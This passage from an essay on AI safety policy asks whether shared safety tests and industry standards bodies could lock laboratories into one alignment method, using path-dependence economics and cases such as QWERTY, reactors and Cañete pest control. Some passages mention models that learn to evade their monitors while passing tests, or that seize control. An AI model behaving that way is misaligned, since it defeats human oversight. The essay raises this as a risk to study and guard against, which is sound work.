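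Hassabis proposes a similar order, with tests becoming compulsory only after they have proved "effective and robust". But he wants the body to exist within months and says formal requirements "could quickly follow". Evidence about rare failures won't arrive that fast. Waiting for it has drawbacks too. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they call a very long wait at the current speed of AI development. Emergency powers, which the bill would grant almost immediately, are one way to act early without deciding which method is best.

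### How a test can select a method

Even if the field adopts common tests and no rule requires a particular method, laboratories could still converge on whichever method does best on the tests.

Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that something like this happened to AI research as a whole. Their history starts in the 1950s and draws on interviews and computational analysis. For the first few decades, researchers explored fairly freely and judged progress through peer review and theoretical agreement. Funding fell in the 1980s after the field disappointed its sponsors. The US government then pushed the field toward benchmarks, in which researchers compete to make the most accurate predictions on a shared set of examples.

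Benchmarks made progress easy to see. Newcomers knew what to work on, and funders could tell whether their money was producing results. But training ever-larger deep learning models was the surest way to raise accuracy, so the field converged on them without anyone requiring it. Explainability, energy use and ethical harms got less attention because the benchmarks didn't measure them.

This history covers one field and can't show what would have happened without benchmarks. Faster computers and more plentiful data might have favored deep learning under any system of evaluation. Koch and Peterson also accept that the narrow approach achieved a great deal, and they treat its success as a challenge to the belief that scientific progress needs free exploration.

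In the same history, a common test also helped a neglected method. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, a neural network had an error rate of about 15%, while the best rival entry had about 26%. Most computer-vision researchers were using other techniques at the time, but within a few years most had switched to neural networks. Without a shared test, supporters of neural networks might have taken much longer to convince them. A benchmark can therefore break up a consensus as well as create one, if a neglected method is better at what the benchmark measures.

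Safety tests are less likely to help in this way, because they usually measure something easier than what people care about. Suppose architecture A gives harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests of familiar kinds and 20% of dangerous requests of new kinds, while architecture B gives harmful answers to 1% of both. If a test uses only familiar requests and the pass mark is 0.5%, A passes and B fails. But B is safer in real use if more than about 4.5% of dangerous requests are of new kinds. These numbers are invented, but iterative alignment is plausibly more like A than some of its rivals are, because developers correct the faults they have already found.

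Tests can also favor a method through their format. Many current evaluations send a prompt to a chat model and grade the reply. Someone could score a Scientist AI this way by putting a conversational program around it, but the score would not reflect its main claimed advantage, that its training gives it no incentive to steer events. A test that only counts refusals would give no credit for a mathematical proof about a guaranteed-safe system. And if a new architecture is slower or less capable, a test that combines usefulness with safety may rank it below a more dangerous product.

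### When laboratories write the tests

The selection effect could be stronger if the companies that take the tests also write them. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports several such complaints about FINRA, the organization Hassabis took as his model. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it, and a former head of enforcement considers its fines too low to make some large firms comply.

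FINRA gained the power to put a "restricted" label on high-risk brokerages, but in the first year it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but it is hard to explain the gap by that alone.

An AI standards body could be lenient in the same way, and it could also exclude competitors. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later. 李 also reports that some people in the industry feared the Authority would make it hard for open-source developers to help write the standards. Meta has its own reasons to resist, and Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their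 own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

Developers can capture the choice between safety architectures without acting in bad faith. People who build language models know how language models fail, so they write tests for those failures. OpenAI's replayed jailbreak conversations, on which Claude did well, are an example. If staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote tests together, the tests would probably catch weaknesses they have already seen but often miss ones that all three companies share.

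Keeping the laboratories out would also cause problems, because much of the relevant expertise is inside them. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The companies were considering scientific advisers for the Authority such as Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, although 李 notes that they had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Independent advisers would help, but they may matter less than who pays the staff and who can change the pass mark.

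### Held-out tests, several tests and expiry dates

A *held-out test* is one that the developer doesn't see in advance. Hassabis proposes that the standards body write its first tests with the laboratories and later create its own in secret. Secrecy prevents a company from training a model on the answers, and it reduces the laboratories' influence over the questions. But a company can train a model for the general type of question, and it learns something about the test each time it submits a model. Held-out tests don't remove the bias toward familiar methods either. If the secret questions resemble the public ones, architecture A in the example above still passes and B still fails. The test writers would have to include new kinds of attack, preferably designed by people who don't work on the prevailing method.

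Using several tests makes it harder for a method to win by being good at one thing, but it matters how the results are combined. If a system has to pass every test, each added test is another chance to exclude a sound but unusual system for an irrelevant reason. If it has to pass only one, developers will choose the easiest. A body could instead publish all the results and require developers to explain any poor ones, which keeps more information but leaves more to the judgment of whoever reads the explanations.

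A *safety case* takes this further. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for AI: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A developer could support the argument about outside controls with monitoring data, whereas LawZero might support the argument about trustworthiness with its theorem about the Predictor and tests of the theorem's assumptions. A safety case is probably the most neutral form an evidence requirement can take. But two safety cases are much harder to compare than two scores, and a reviewer who has seen 50 arguments about fine-tuned language models may be unreasonably suspicious of the first one about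 a different kind of system.

Expiry dates remove tests that are no longer useful. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations about every quarter and replacing those that are out of date or that every model now passes. If a test lapses unless renewed, its supporters have to show that it still predicts something, whereas a permanent test stays until critics get it removed. Frequent changes make it harder to compare models from different years and favor companies with large compliance teams. A body could limit both problems by keeping a few old tests for comparison, without a pass mark, and changing the tests that determine whether a company may release its model. It would still need a way to replace a standard that had already failed, which is harder than letting one lapse on schedule. An expiry date is probably most important for requirements like readable reasoning, because laboratories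 will design their models around them.

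## How a worse method could win and stay: the theory

If an old standard expires, laboratories are free to change their methods, but they might not. Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies is the best-known account of how lock-in can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. His model depends on *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. It also makes some strong assumptions, not all of which fit safety methods.

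### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the article, Arthur imagines a large number of people who all own the same outdated machine. Each machine wears out at an unpredictable time, and its owner must then choose technology A or B and keep it from then on. Half of the people, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next person who adopts it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

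The economic historian Douglas Puffert quantifies this in *Path Dependence*. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B.

| | Payoff from choosing A | Payoff from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

A type S person gives up B for A when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which means A's lead, *a* − *b*, is greater than 20. In general, the lead must exceed the strength of the person's preference (here 2) divided by the gain from each adoption (here 0.1). By the same calculation, type R people switch to B once B leads by more than 20.

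Until one technology has such a lead, everybody follows their own preference. Each adoption therefore raises or lowers the lead by one, depending on which type of person happens to arrive, as in a series of coin tosses. But once A leads by more than 20, both types choose A, so every new adoption increases the lead and it can never shrink again in the model.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a version of the "gambler's ruin" problem, in which a gambler bets on coin tosses until he either reaches a target or loses everything. With Puffert's numbers, lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average, assuming indifferent people stay with their natural preference. If early luck puts A ten adoptions ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%. If type R people preferred A by 4 instead of 2, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, and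 A would win about two times in three.

Without increasing returns, the effects of early luck would fade. If a technology became less attractive as more people used it, as hydropower does once the best dam sites are taken, people would move toward whichever technology was behind, and the two would share the market. Arthur notes that they can also share it if the gains from adoption level off. Suppose each technology stops improving after 15 adoptions. It can then gain at most 1.5, which is too little to overcome a preference of 2, so neither technology ever wins over the other's supporters.

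### A better technology that nobody starts

In this first version of the model, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's 1989 article also gives a numerical example in which all adopters have the same preferences and one technology is better in the long run. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3.

| Adoptions so far | Next payoff from A | Next payoff from B | Total payoff if all chose A | Total payoff if all chose B |
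|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 330 | 210 |
| 70 | 17 | 25 | 910 | 910 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 | 1,450 | 1,750 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. After a hundred adoptions, the group's total is 1,450, but it would have been 1,750 if everyone had chosen B.

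These totals are based on the assumption that payoffs rise once every ten adoptions, which the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They give B's total as 2,090 and say that B becomes the better choice after 50 adoptions, but under their assumption the total is 1,750 and B becomes the better choice after 70.

Everyone in this example makes the best choice for themselves. The first 30 people would get 120 less in total by choosing B, and the last 60 would get 420 more. Early adopters would have to give up some of their own gains for improvements that only later adopters enjoy, and the model includes no way for later adopters to compensate them. The result doesn't depend on luck, since it is the same whatever order people arrive in.

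Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then the conditions change. This can also happen with Puffert's numbers. Suppose the first 30 people are type R and everyone after them is type S. A leads by 30 when the first type S person arrives, so that person chooses A, and so does everyone after them. If only 15 type R people had come first, the type S people would have chosen B, and B would have taken over.

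This version most resembles the worry about AI safety. RLHF suits models whose answers people can judge. Laboratories may need another method once models give answers that people can't judge, but by then they will have many years of experience with RLHF.

### Technologies whose merits nobody knows

In Arthur's example, the payoffs are definite numbers. In *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), the economist Robin Cowan studied the choice between technologies whose merits are unknown. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarize the model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. The technology in use therefore improves and becomes better understood, while the other stays as it was.

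Some errors last much longer than others. People who overrate a technology use it and learn from experience that they were wrong, but people who underrate it don't use it, so they get no new evidence. For example, suppose a method would succeed in 80% of trials, but people abandon it for good if the first two trials fail. They have a 4% chance of abandoning it because of bad luck.

Better planning would help, but it would not remove the problem. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on the same kind of choice, replaces the free market with a central authority that decides which technology to use in each period. The authority gets better results on average than the market because it considers what today's trial will teach later users. One technology still eventually takes the whole market, and it may be the worse one, because the authority stops running trials once the likely benefit of another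 is too small to justify its cost.

A regulator or a group of laboratories that coordinated its research would be in the same position. It could choose more carefully than separate companies do, but it would still sometimes choose wrongly.

### Which errors count as failures

Liebowitz and Margolis think that much of the writing on path dependence confuses three situations, which they call degrees:

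- In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Two methods might be equally good, so it doesn't matter which one people picked.
- In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In *third-degree* path dependence, the choice is worse and the error was avoidable. Somebody knew enough to choose better, and there was a workable way to do it at a cost lower than the benefit.

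They argue that only the third degree is a market failure, and that it should be rare because people can profit from correcting an avoidable error. In the example above, an owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first users and charge later ones more. An owner of A could do the same, but B creates more value in total, so its owner can afford to offer more. With 100 adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and B's owner up to 1,750. If nobody owns the technologies, adopters could agree to choose B.

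In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis add that the example needs a fairly special pattern of payoffs, in which the technology that is worse at first also gains more from each adoption. If both technologies gained equally, the first adopter's choice would be right for everyone. They also think that foresight is often enough for people to choose the better technology. If payoffs depend on how many people eventually adopt a technology, and everyone expects 100 adopters, everyone can see that B will be better. This argument is less convincing, because a person who expects the other 99 to choose A should still choose A. People need to know that B would be better and also have a reason to expect others to choose it.

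Puffert answers that the economists who developed the theory were mostly interested in cases of imperfect foresight, where nobody could have fixed the problem. The economic historian Paul David had pointed out in 1987 that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. So the two sides disagree more about whether an error that nobody could have foreseen deserves attention than about how such errors arise, where they are closer than they seem.

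The distinction between second- and third-degree path dependence makes sense for an economist who wants to know whether markets fail. It is less useful for someone deciding how to run AI safety research, because a catastrophe is equally bad whether or not anybody could have predicted it. The distinction also takes people's knowledge as given. Liebowitz and Margolis do discuss cases in which people could have learned more by spending money, such as electric cars in the early 1900s, but they object that nobody can know what the research would have found. That is a good objection to blaming people in the past, but a poor reason not to pay for an experiment now.

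### What accumulates behind a safety method

A safety method can lock in as Arthur described only if using it makes it more attractive to later users and the improvement does not carry over to its rivals. Only some of the prevailing methods' advantages work this way.

Tools and trained staff fit the model fairly well. Programmers have written public software for fine-tuning models on human preferences, so a new developer doesn't have to build it. People who can spot a faulty reward model take that skill with them when they change employers. Because far more people work on iterative alignment than on replacements such as Scientist AI, most of this practical knowledge is about one method. But general skills, such as running large training jobs and designing tests, are useful for almost any approach. AI systems that write research code also make missing tools easier to build.

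Companies keep most of their feedback data private, so one company's collection of human ratings makes RLHF cheaper for that company but not for its competitors. This can keep the company using RLHF without leading the rest of the field to do the same. The advantage may also be shrinking. Constitutional methods need fewer human ratings, so a company that starts late has less to collect.

A method's commercial value mostly gives it a head start. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model it had trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. RLHF was therefore worth using even for the first company to try it. In Arthur's example, commercial value explains why A starts at 10 and has little to do with how fast A improves. But sales also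 pay for further work on the method, so the head start can become a lasting advantage.

Compatibility with existing models is probably the strongest advantage. Each time a laboratory trains a more capable language model, every method that works on language models can be applied to a more useful product, even if the method itself hasn't improved. A method that needs a different kind of system benefits much less. This disadvantage is greatest for the long-term form of Scientist AI, which is trained from scratch, and much smaller when Scientist AI supervises a conventional model.

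Some of the gains do carry over to rivals, which greatly delays lock-in in the model. Suppose each adoption raises the adopted technology's payoff by 0.1, as before, but also raises the other's by 0.05. A type S person now switches to A only when A leads by more than 40 adoptions, instead of 20. The average time to lock-in rises from 441 adoptions to 1,681, because it grows with the square of the lead needed. If all of the gain carried over, lock-in would never happen.

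Such transfer has happened in AI safety. Better general-purpose models helped both ARIA's work on guaranteed-safe AI and research on debate, which needs large models. Work on the prevailing kind of AI has therefore been partly helpful to these approaches.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, described a similar process within AI research in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

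Her main example is the deep neural network, which has many layers of simple processing units. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training such networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks need huge numbers of simple calculations done at the same time, and ordinary processors do most of their work in sequence. Meanwhile, many AI researchers worked on systems that followed explicit logical rules, which suited the computers and programming languages they had. In the 2000s, some researchers began to use graphics chips, developed for video games, which do many calculations at once. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats with a project a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

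Graphics chips were a "small event" in Arthur's sense, a development outside the competition between AI methods that helped to decide it. Hooker worries that such events will become less likely to help a neglected idea, because companies now design chips for the neural networks that are already popular. An idea that needs a different pattern of calculation looks slow and expensive on these chips, so few people work on it, and chip designers have little reason to support it. She gives capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, as an example of a promising idea that runs badly on current hardware.

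Hooker's essay relies on selected cases, and it can't show how many ideas failed because of hardware and how many were simply bad. In her main example, the neglected idea also won in the end, though that took more than 20 years and happened partly because another industry had paid for the chips.

The available trained models affect most safety methods' chances more than the available chips do. LawZero's Predictor, for example, would be a neural network and could presumably run on the same hardware as ChatGPT. But a researcher with a new way to fine-tune a language model can download one and have a result within days, while a researcher who wants to train a different kind of system has to pay for the training first. If the second researcher can afford only a small system, readers may blame the idea for poor results caused by the small budget.

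### Who could profit from a better method

Liebowitz and Margolis expect owners and investors to rescue a better technology. That can happen with a safety method only if someone can tell that it is better and can collect enough of the benefit.

Companies could collect some of the value of a better safety method. A hospital might pay more for an AI system that invents fewer facts, and a developer could patent a method or keep it secret. But much of the value of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who never buy the product. Suppose customers get all of A's 1,450, but a third of B's 1,750 is protection for everyone else. B is then worth only about 1,167 to its customers, and its owner can no longer outbid the owner of A, although B is still better for society. Laws that made developers pay for the harm they cause could correct part of this, but a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe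 that costs more than it owns.

It is also hard to show customers that one method is safer. Buyers of video recorders could see how long a tape lasted, but nobody can see directly that one model is less likely than another to seize control in a situation that has never occurred. An investor who backed the safer method would have to persuade customers with theory and indirect tests, and a competitor with a worse method could offer impressive test results too.

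The leading AI companies may be the best hope for the market solution. Arthur's adopters are numerous and small, and each chooses only once, whereas the few leading AI companies each train one model after another. A company that learns to use a better method on this year's model can apply that experience to next year's, so it has more reason than Arthur's early adopters to accept a poor result at first. Google DeepMind's work on debate and Anthropic's on interpretability fit this pattern. But a company that fears losing its position within a year won't give much weight to benefits three years away, and it is most likely to put off methods that reduce its models' abilities in the meantime.

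Charities and governments can pay for the early stages without needing a profit. The cost depends heavily on when they start. In Arthur's example, a funder who acts at the beginning has to offer the first adopters of B a total of 90 to make B as attractive to them as A. After that, people choose B without help. The cost rises to 180 if 30 people have already adopted A, and to 450 if 90 have. Arthur recommended acting early for this reason, but he also warned that it can be hard to tell which technology will be better, and that exploring many unknown ones has obvious costs.

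If companies voluntarily adopt a worse method, they can still try another. A rule can take away that option and so prevent the market from correcting the mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis were much less confident that better alternatives would win outside markets, where an entrepreneur often can't get rich by supplying them. They were also less sure that the law escapes path dependence when new law develops out of old law. So even someone who accepts their argument about markets has some reason to worry about a law that prescribes one safety method.

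### Where the comparison with products fails

In Arthur's model, adopting one technology means not adopting the other, but a laboratory can at the same time use RLHF, filter its training data and have a second model check the first. Lock-in in the strict sense therefore mainly threatens approaches that would replace the usual training sequence, such as iterated amplification or a Scientist AI built from scratch. An approach that adds another layer can spread without displacing anything, though it still has to compete for staff and computing power.

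Safety methods also have weaker network effects than many products. A telephone is useless if nobody else has a compatible one, but Anthropic's training method works equally well whether or not OpenAI uses it. Laboratories benefit from each other's adoption mainly through shared knowledge, and a company can learn a new method without waiting for the others to adopt it. A small research group can improve a method that no company has adopted, whereas the technologies in Arthur's model improve only when people use them.

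These differences make permanent lock-in less likely than Arthur's model suggests. But his model is too optimistic in at least one respect, because it assumes that adopters know what each technology is worth to them when they choose. In Cowan's model, they have to learn this from use. Companies that use a safety method in a billion ordinary conversations can learn a lot about how often it fails there, but very little about what a much more capable model would do with a real chance to escape control. If a rival method is better only in that situation, ordinary use will make the established method look steadily better tested without producing the evidence that would favor the rival.

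## What the historical cases of lock-in show

The theory shows that a worse technology can win and stay dominant, but only history can show how often this happens. Economists have mostly debated this using a few famous cases. A case supports the worry about early convergence only if the winner was worse than a rival, early events decided the outcome, and the outcome lasted after people had good reason to change. Most of the famous cases clearly meet one or two of these conditions, but it is doubtful whether they meet the rest.

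### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the standard keyboard the classic example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes began work on his typewriter in the 1860s. Each key swung a metal bar up against the paper, and the bars tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production. At the start of the 1880s the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some of the rivals that soon appeared had no bars to jam. Two of these had a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in one row, which can spell more than 70% of English words.

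David argued that touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. From the late 1880s, typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. An office that bought QWERTY machines could hire these typists, and a person who learned QWERTY could work in more offices. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn one, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. By then, better machines were removing the mechanical reason for the layout.

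To show that QWERTY was worse, David compared it with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retrained typists reportedly sped up enough to repay the cost of their training within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. In a Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 took extra training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the Navy's report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, also seems to have run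 the experiment himself.

In the 1950s the federal government considered moving its typists to Dvorak's keyboard and commissioned a test from Earl Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Strong tested 20 typists, found the Dvorak group less accurate, and concluded in 1956 that the results couldn't justify a change. The retrained typists had needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. Galbraith and Kay call the study carefully controlled and unbiased, but Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of opposing the new keyboard before he tested it and of withholding his raw data. Both government studies were too small to support a strong conclusion.

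Later research suggests that Dvorak is modestly faster than QWERTY. The economist Neil Kay (2011) notes in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found speed advantages of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. If retraining takes 100 hours and raises speed by 5%, a typist needs roughly 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. That is about a year for a full-time typist and much longer for everyone else, so people who already know QWERTY are mostly right to keep it. A beginner would lose little by learning Dvorak instead, as long as compatible machines were easy to find.

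It is harder to say whether early luck decided the outcome. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality* (2013), Kay explained why QWERTY worked so well on the first typewriters. Their type bars hung in a ring, and neighboring bars were the most likely to jam. There weren't enough other characters to separate all the letters, so Sholes put letters side by side that rarely occur together in English. Kay searched the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters whose bars would have been neighbors. He found 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. Kay argued that QWERTY would beat Dvorak every time if history were rerun.

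This is good evidence that QWERTY wasn't a random arrangement. But Dvorak's keyboard didn't exist in the 1870s, and the rivals at the time included machines without typebars, on which Sholes's solution had no value. Kay also accepts, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, that the layout outlived its advantage. From 1897 a new kind of typewriter let people see what they were typing, but its bars were arranged differently, so it lost the benefit of Sholes's layout. The makers kept QWERTY because it was already the standard, and typewriters went on jamming for decades. The layout also spread to Spain, although Kay found 1,330 risky letter pairs in a Spanish novel in the part of the layout that the French and Italian versions had changed, where the French version would have had none.

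Kay's earlier paper used similar evidence to support David. The two conclusions differ mainly in what counts as a historical accident. Sholes solved a real problem well, and typists kept his solution long after the problem had changed. This fits the version of Arthur's model in which conditions change after adoption.

Almost anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, but very few people do. Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence that QWERTY survives on its merits. It is at least evidence that the loss from using QWERTY is small, since people tolerate small losses for a long time but might be quicker to abandon a keyboard that was 50% slower.

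### Video recorders

Sony's Betamax reached shops in 1975, about a year before JVC's VHS, but lost to it. Mises Daily, published by a free-market institute, describes the two as nearly identical except that Sony chose a smaller cassette that held one hour of tape, while VHS held two. Puffert adds that early Betamax tapes were too short for an American football game. JVC also shared its design with several large manufacturers, and shops and suppliers increasingly backed VHS because they expected others to. Film rental, which Arthur had used to explain the result, became important only after VHS had a strong lead.

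Liebowitz and Margolis showed that Betamax wasn't better than VHS for most buyers, although its reputation for picture quality had led Arthur to suggest tentatively that it might be. Increasing returns still helped to drive Betamax off the market. DVDs displaced VHS in the 2000s, when people had something clearly better to switch to.

### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s and 1960s, the main alternatives used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combined a gas coolant with a graphite moderator.

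Robin Cowan, the economist who modeled technologies of unknown merit, published a study of the contest between reactor designs in 1990. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose pressurized water, a type of light-water reactor, for the US Navy because it was compact enough to fit inside a submarine. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The government also wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power before its Cold War rivals did, and the Navy's program had a design ready. The first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor from that program. As Puffert summarizes Cowan's argument, the political value of a quick demonstration outweighed the value of finding the most efficient design. Engineers then gained experience mostly with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant.

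In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices that turned out to be far too low, and the orders added to the design's lead. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water, so the early lead had a lasting effect.

The evidence that light water was worse is much weaker. Cowan argued that there were scientific and engineering reasons to think the alternatives might have been better if they had been developed equally. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and refuel without shutting down, and in the 1980s Canada's were among the most reliable in the world. Gas-cooled reactors run hotter, so they can turn more of their heat into electricity. But heavy water is expensive, and gas-cooled plants had serious trouble. Britain began building Dungeness B in 1965 and got no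 electricity from it until 1983. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado spent most of its short life out of service and closed in 1989.

Supporters of the alternatives can rightly reply that engineers had far less practice with them, but that also makes it very hard to test which designs were better. A neglected design may perform badly because it is a bad design or because people neglected it. Comparing today's best language model with a small Scientist AI would have the same problem. The fairest test would develop both to a similar level first, but people hope to avoid that expense by choosing early.

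The reactors also show that a method can win by a standard that later matters less. A reactor's size is critical in a submarine but much less important in a power station on land, which has plenty of room. Similarly, RLHF's commercial success is weak evidence about how to control much more capable systems.

### Pest control

In pest control, chemical spraying competed with *integrated pest management*, which relies partly on predatory insects to eat the harmful ones. Cowan and Philip Gunby (1996) argued that farmers often stay with chemicals because their neighbors do. Puffert explains that spray drifts onto nearby fields and kills the predators there, so a farmer who wants to rely on predators needs all the surrounding farms to stop spraying too. In a large farming area, persuading everyone can be too difficult.

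Farmers had good reason to start using DDT and similar insecticides in the 1940s, because the chemicals were cheap and very effective. But spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed, and it kills the predators that had been controlling other species.

Cotton growers in Peru's Cañete Valley went through the whole cycle in less than ten years. They adopted the new insecticides around 1949, and their yields rose from about 490 kilograms per hectare in 1950 to about 730 in 1954. Then pests became resistant, and insects that had never been a problem began to damage the crop. The growers sprayed more often and with stronger mixtures, but by 1956 yields had fallen to about 330. The valley then banned the synthetic insecticides on all its farms, went back to older ones such as arsenic and nicotine compounds, and brought in predatory insects. Yields soon recovered.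 The ban also solved the problem of drift, which no grower could have solved alone.

Cotton growers in south Texas had to make a similar change after the late 1960s, when the tobacco budworm had become resistant to the available insecticides. But farmers elsewhere mostly kept spraying, often with newer products, and the world used about twice as much pesticide in 2022 as in 1990. So the lock-in ended locally, where the chemicals stopped working.

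Of these cases, Cañete is the closest to a protection that fails because its target adapts. Training against a monitor can likewise leave behind the bad behavior the monitor misses, and attackers learn which requests get past a filter. In both situations, a sudden failure can follow several years of good results, as it did in Cañete.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. Unlike a cotton grower, a laboratory can change its method without waiting for its competitors. But Cañete's growers changed course because their failure was survivable and they could see the insects eating the crop, whereas a model that had learned to evade its monitor would produce reassuring test results.

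### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is a better comparison for a scientific field. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. According to the hypothesis, this buildup leads to the other damage, including tangles of a second protein called tau, the death of nerve cells and finally dementia.

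Critics say the amyloid hypothesis crowded out its rivals. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that researchers with other ideas had struggled to win grants, publish in leading journals and find investors. Many of the more than two dozen scientists she interviewed blamed influential supporters of the hypothesis. Their complaints agree with each other, but rejected applicants often think the reviewers were biased, and nobody knows how many of the rejected ideas were good.

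But the amyloid hypothesis took the lead because it had better evidence than any rival. In the 1990s geneticists found that some families with early-onset Alzheimer's had mutations in genes that affect how the body makes amyloid. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of one of these genes, and most develop amyloid plaques by middle age. However, this evidence came largely from rare inherited forms of the disease, and most patients have neither these mutations nor Down syndrome.

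For two decades, drugs based on the idea failed. Large trials of bapineuzumab, solanezumab and verubecestat ended between 2012 and 2018 without a clear benefit to patients. Supporters answered that the trials had treated people too late or removed too little amyloid. They turned out to be partly right, although almost any hypothesis can be defended this way. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, the antibody lecanemab removed much of the amyloid. Over 18 months, patients who took it got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. Another antibody, donanemab, also slowed the decline in a trial published in 2023.

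A difference of 0.45 points is small, and some doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice it. Both drugs can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The trials are decent evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease, but not that the field divided its effort well, because a neglected approach might have helped patients more or sooner.

Rival approaches have also done poorly since then. Several antibodies against tau failed in trials. In November 2025 semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would reduce inflammation in the brain, failed to slow Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 participants in total. These failures weaken the claim that the amyloid hypothesis kept an effective treatment from patients. But as with gas-cooled reactors, researchers had done less work on the alternatives.

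Regulators may have added to amyloid's advantage. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the antibody aducanumab because it removed amyloid, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients. The agency's outside advisers had found the direct evidence of a benefit inadequate. A drug that reduced inflammation had no accepted marker of this kind, so its maker would have had to show in a long, expensive trial that it slowed mental decline. AI safety tests could favor the prevailing method in the same way if regulators accept an indirect measure that suits it.

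The amyloid hypothesis has lost some of its dominance. By 2023, fewer than a quarter of the Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials targeted amyloid, according to an annual review by Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues. Repeated failures contributed to this shift, as did US government spending on dementia research, which grew several-fold in the decade after 2014 and let funders support other ideas without taking much away from amyloid. The change still took more than 20 years, largely because each test needed hundreds of patients and a year or more. AI researchers get most of their results much faster, but not results about how a far more capable system would behave.

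### Which cases people remember

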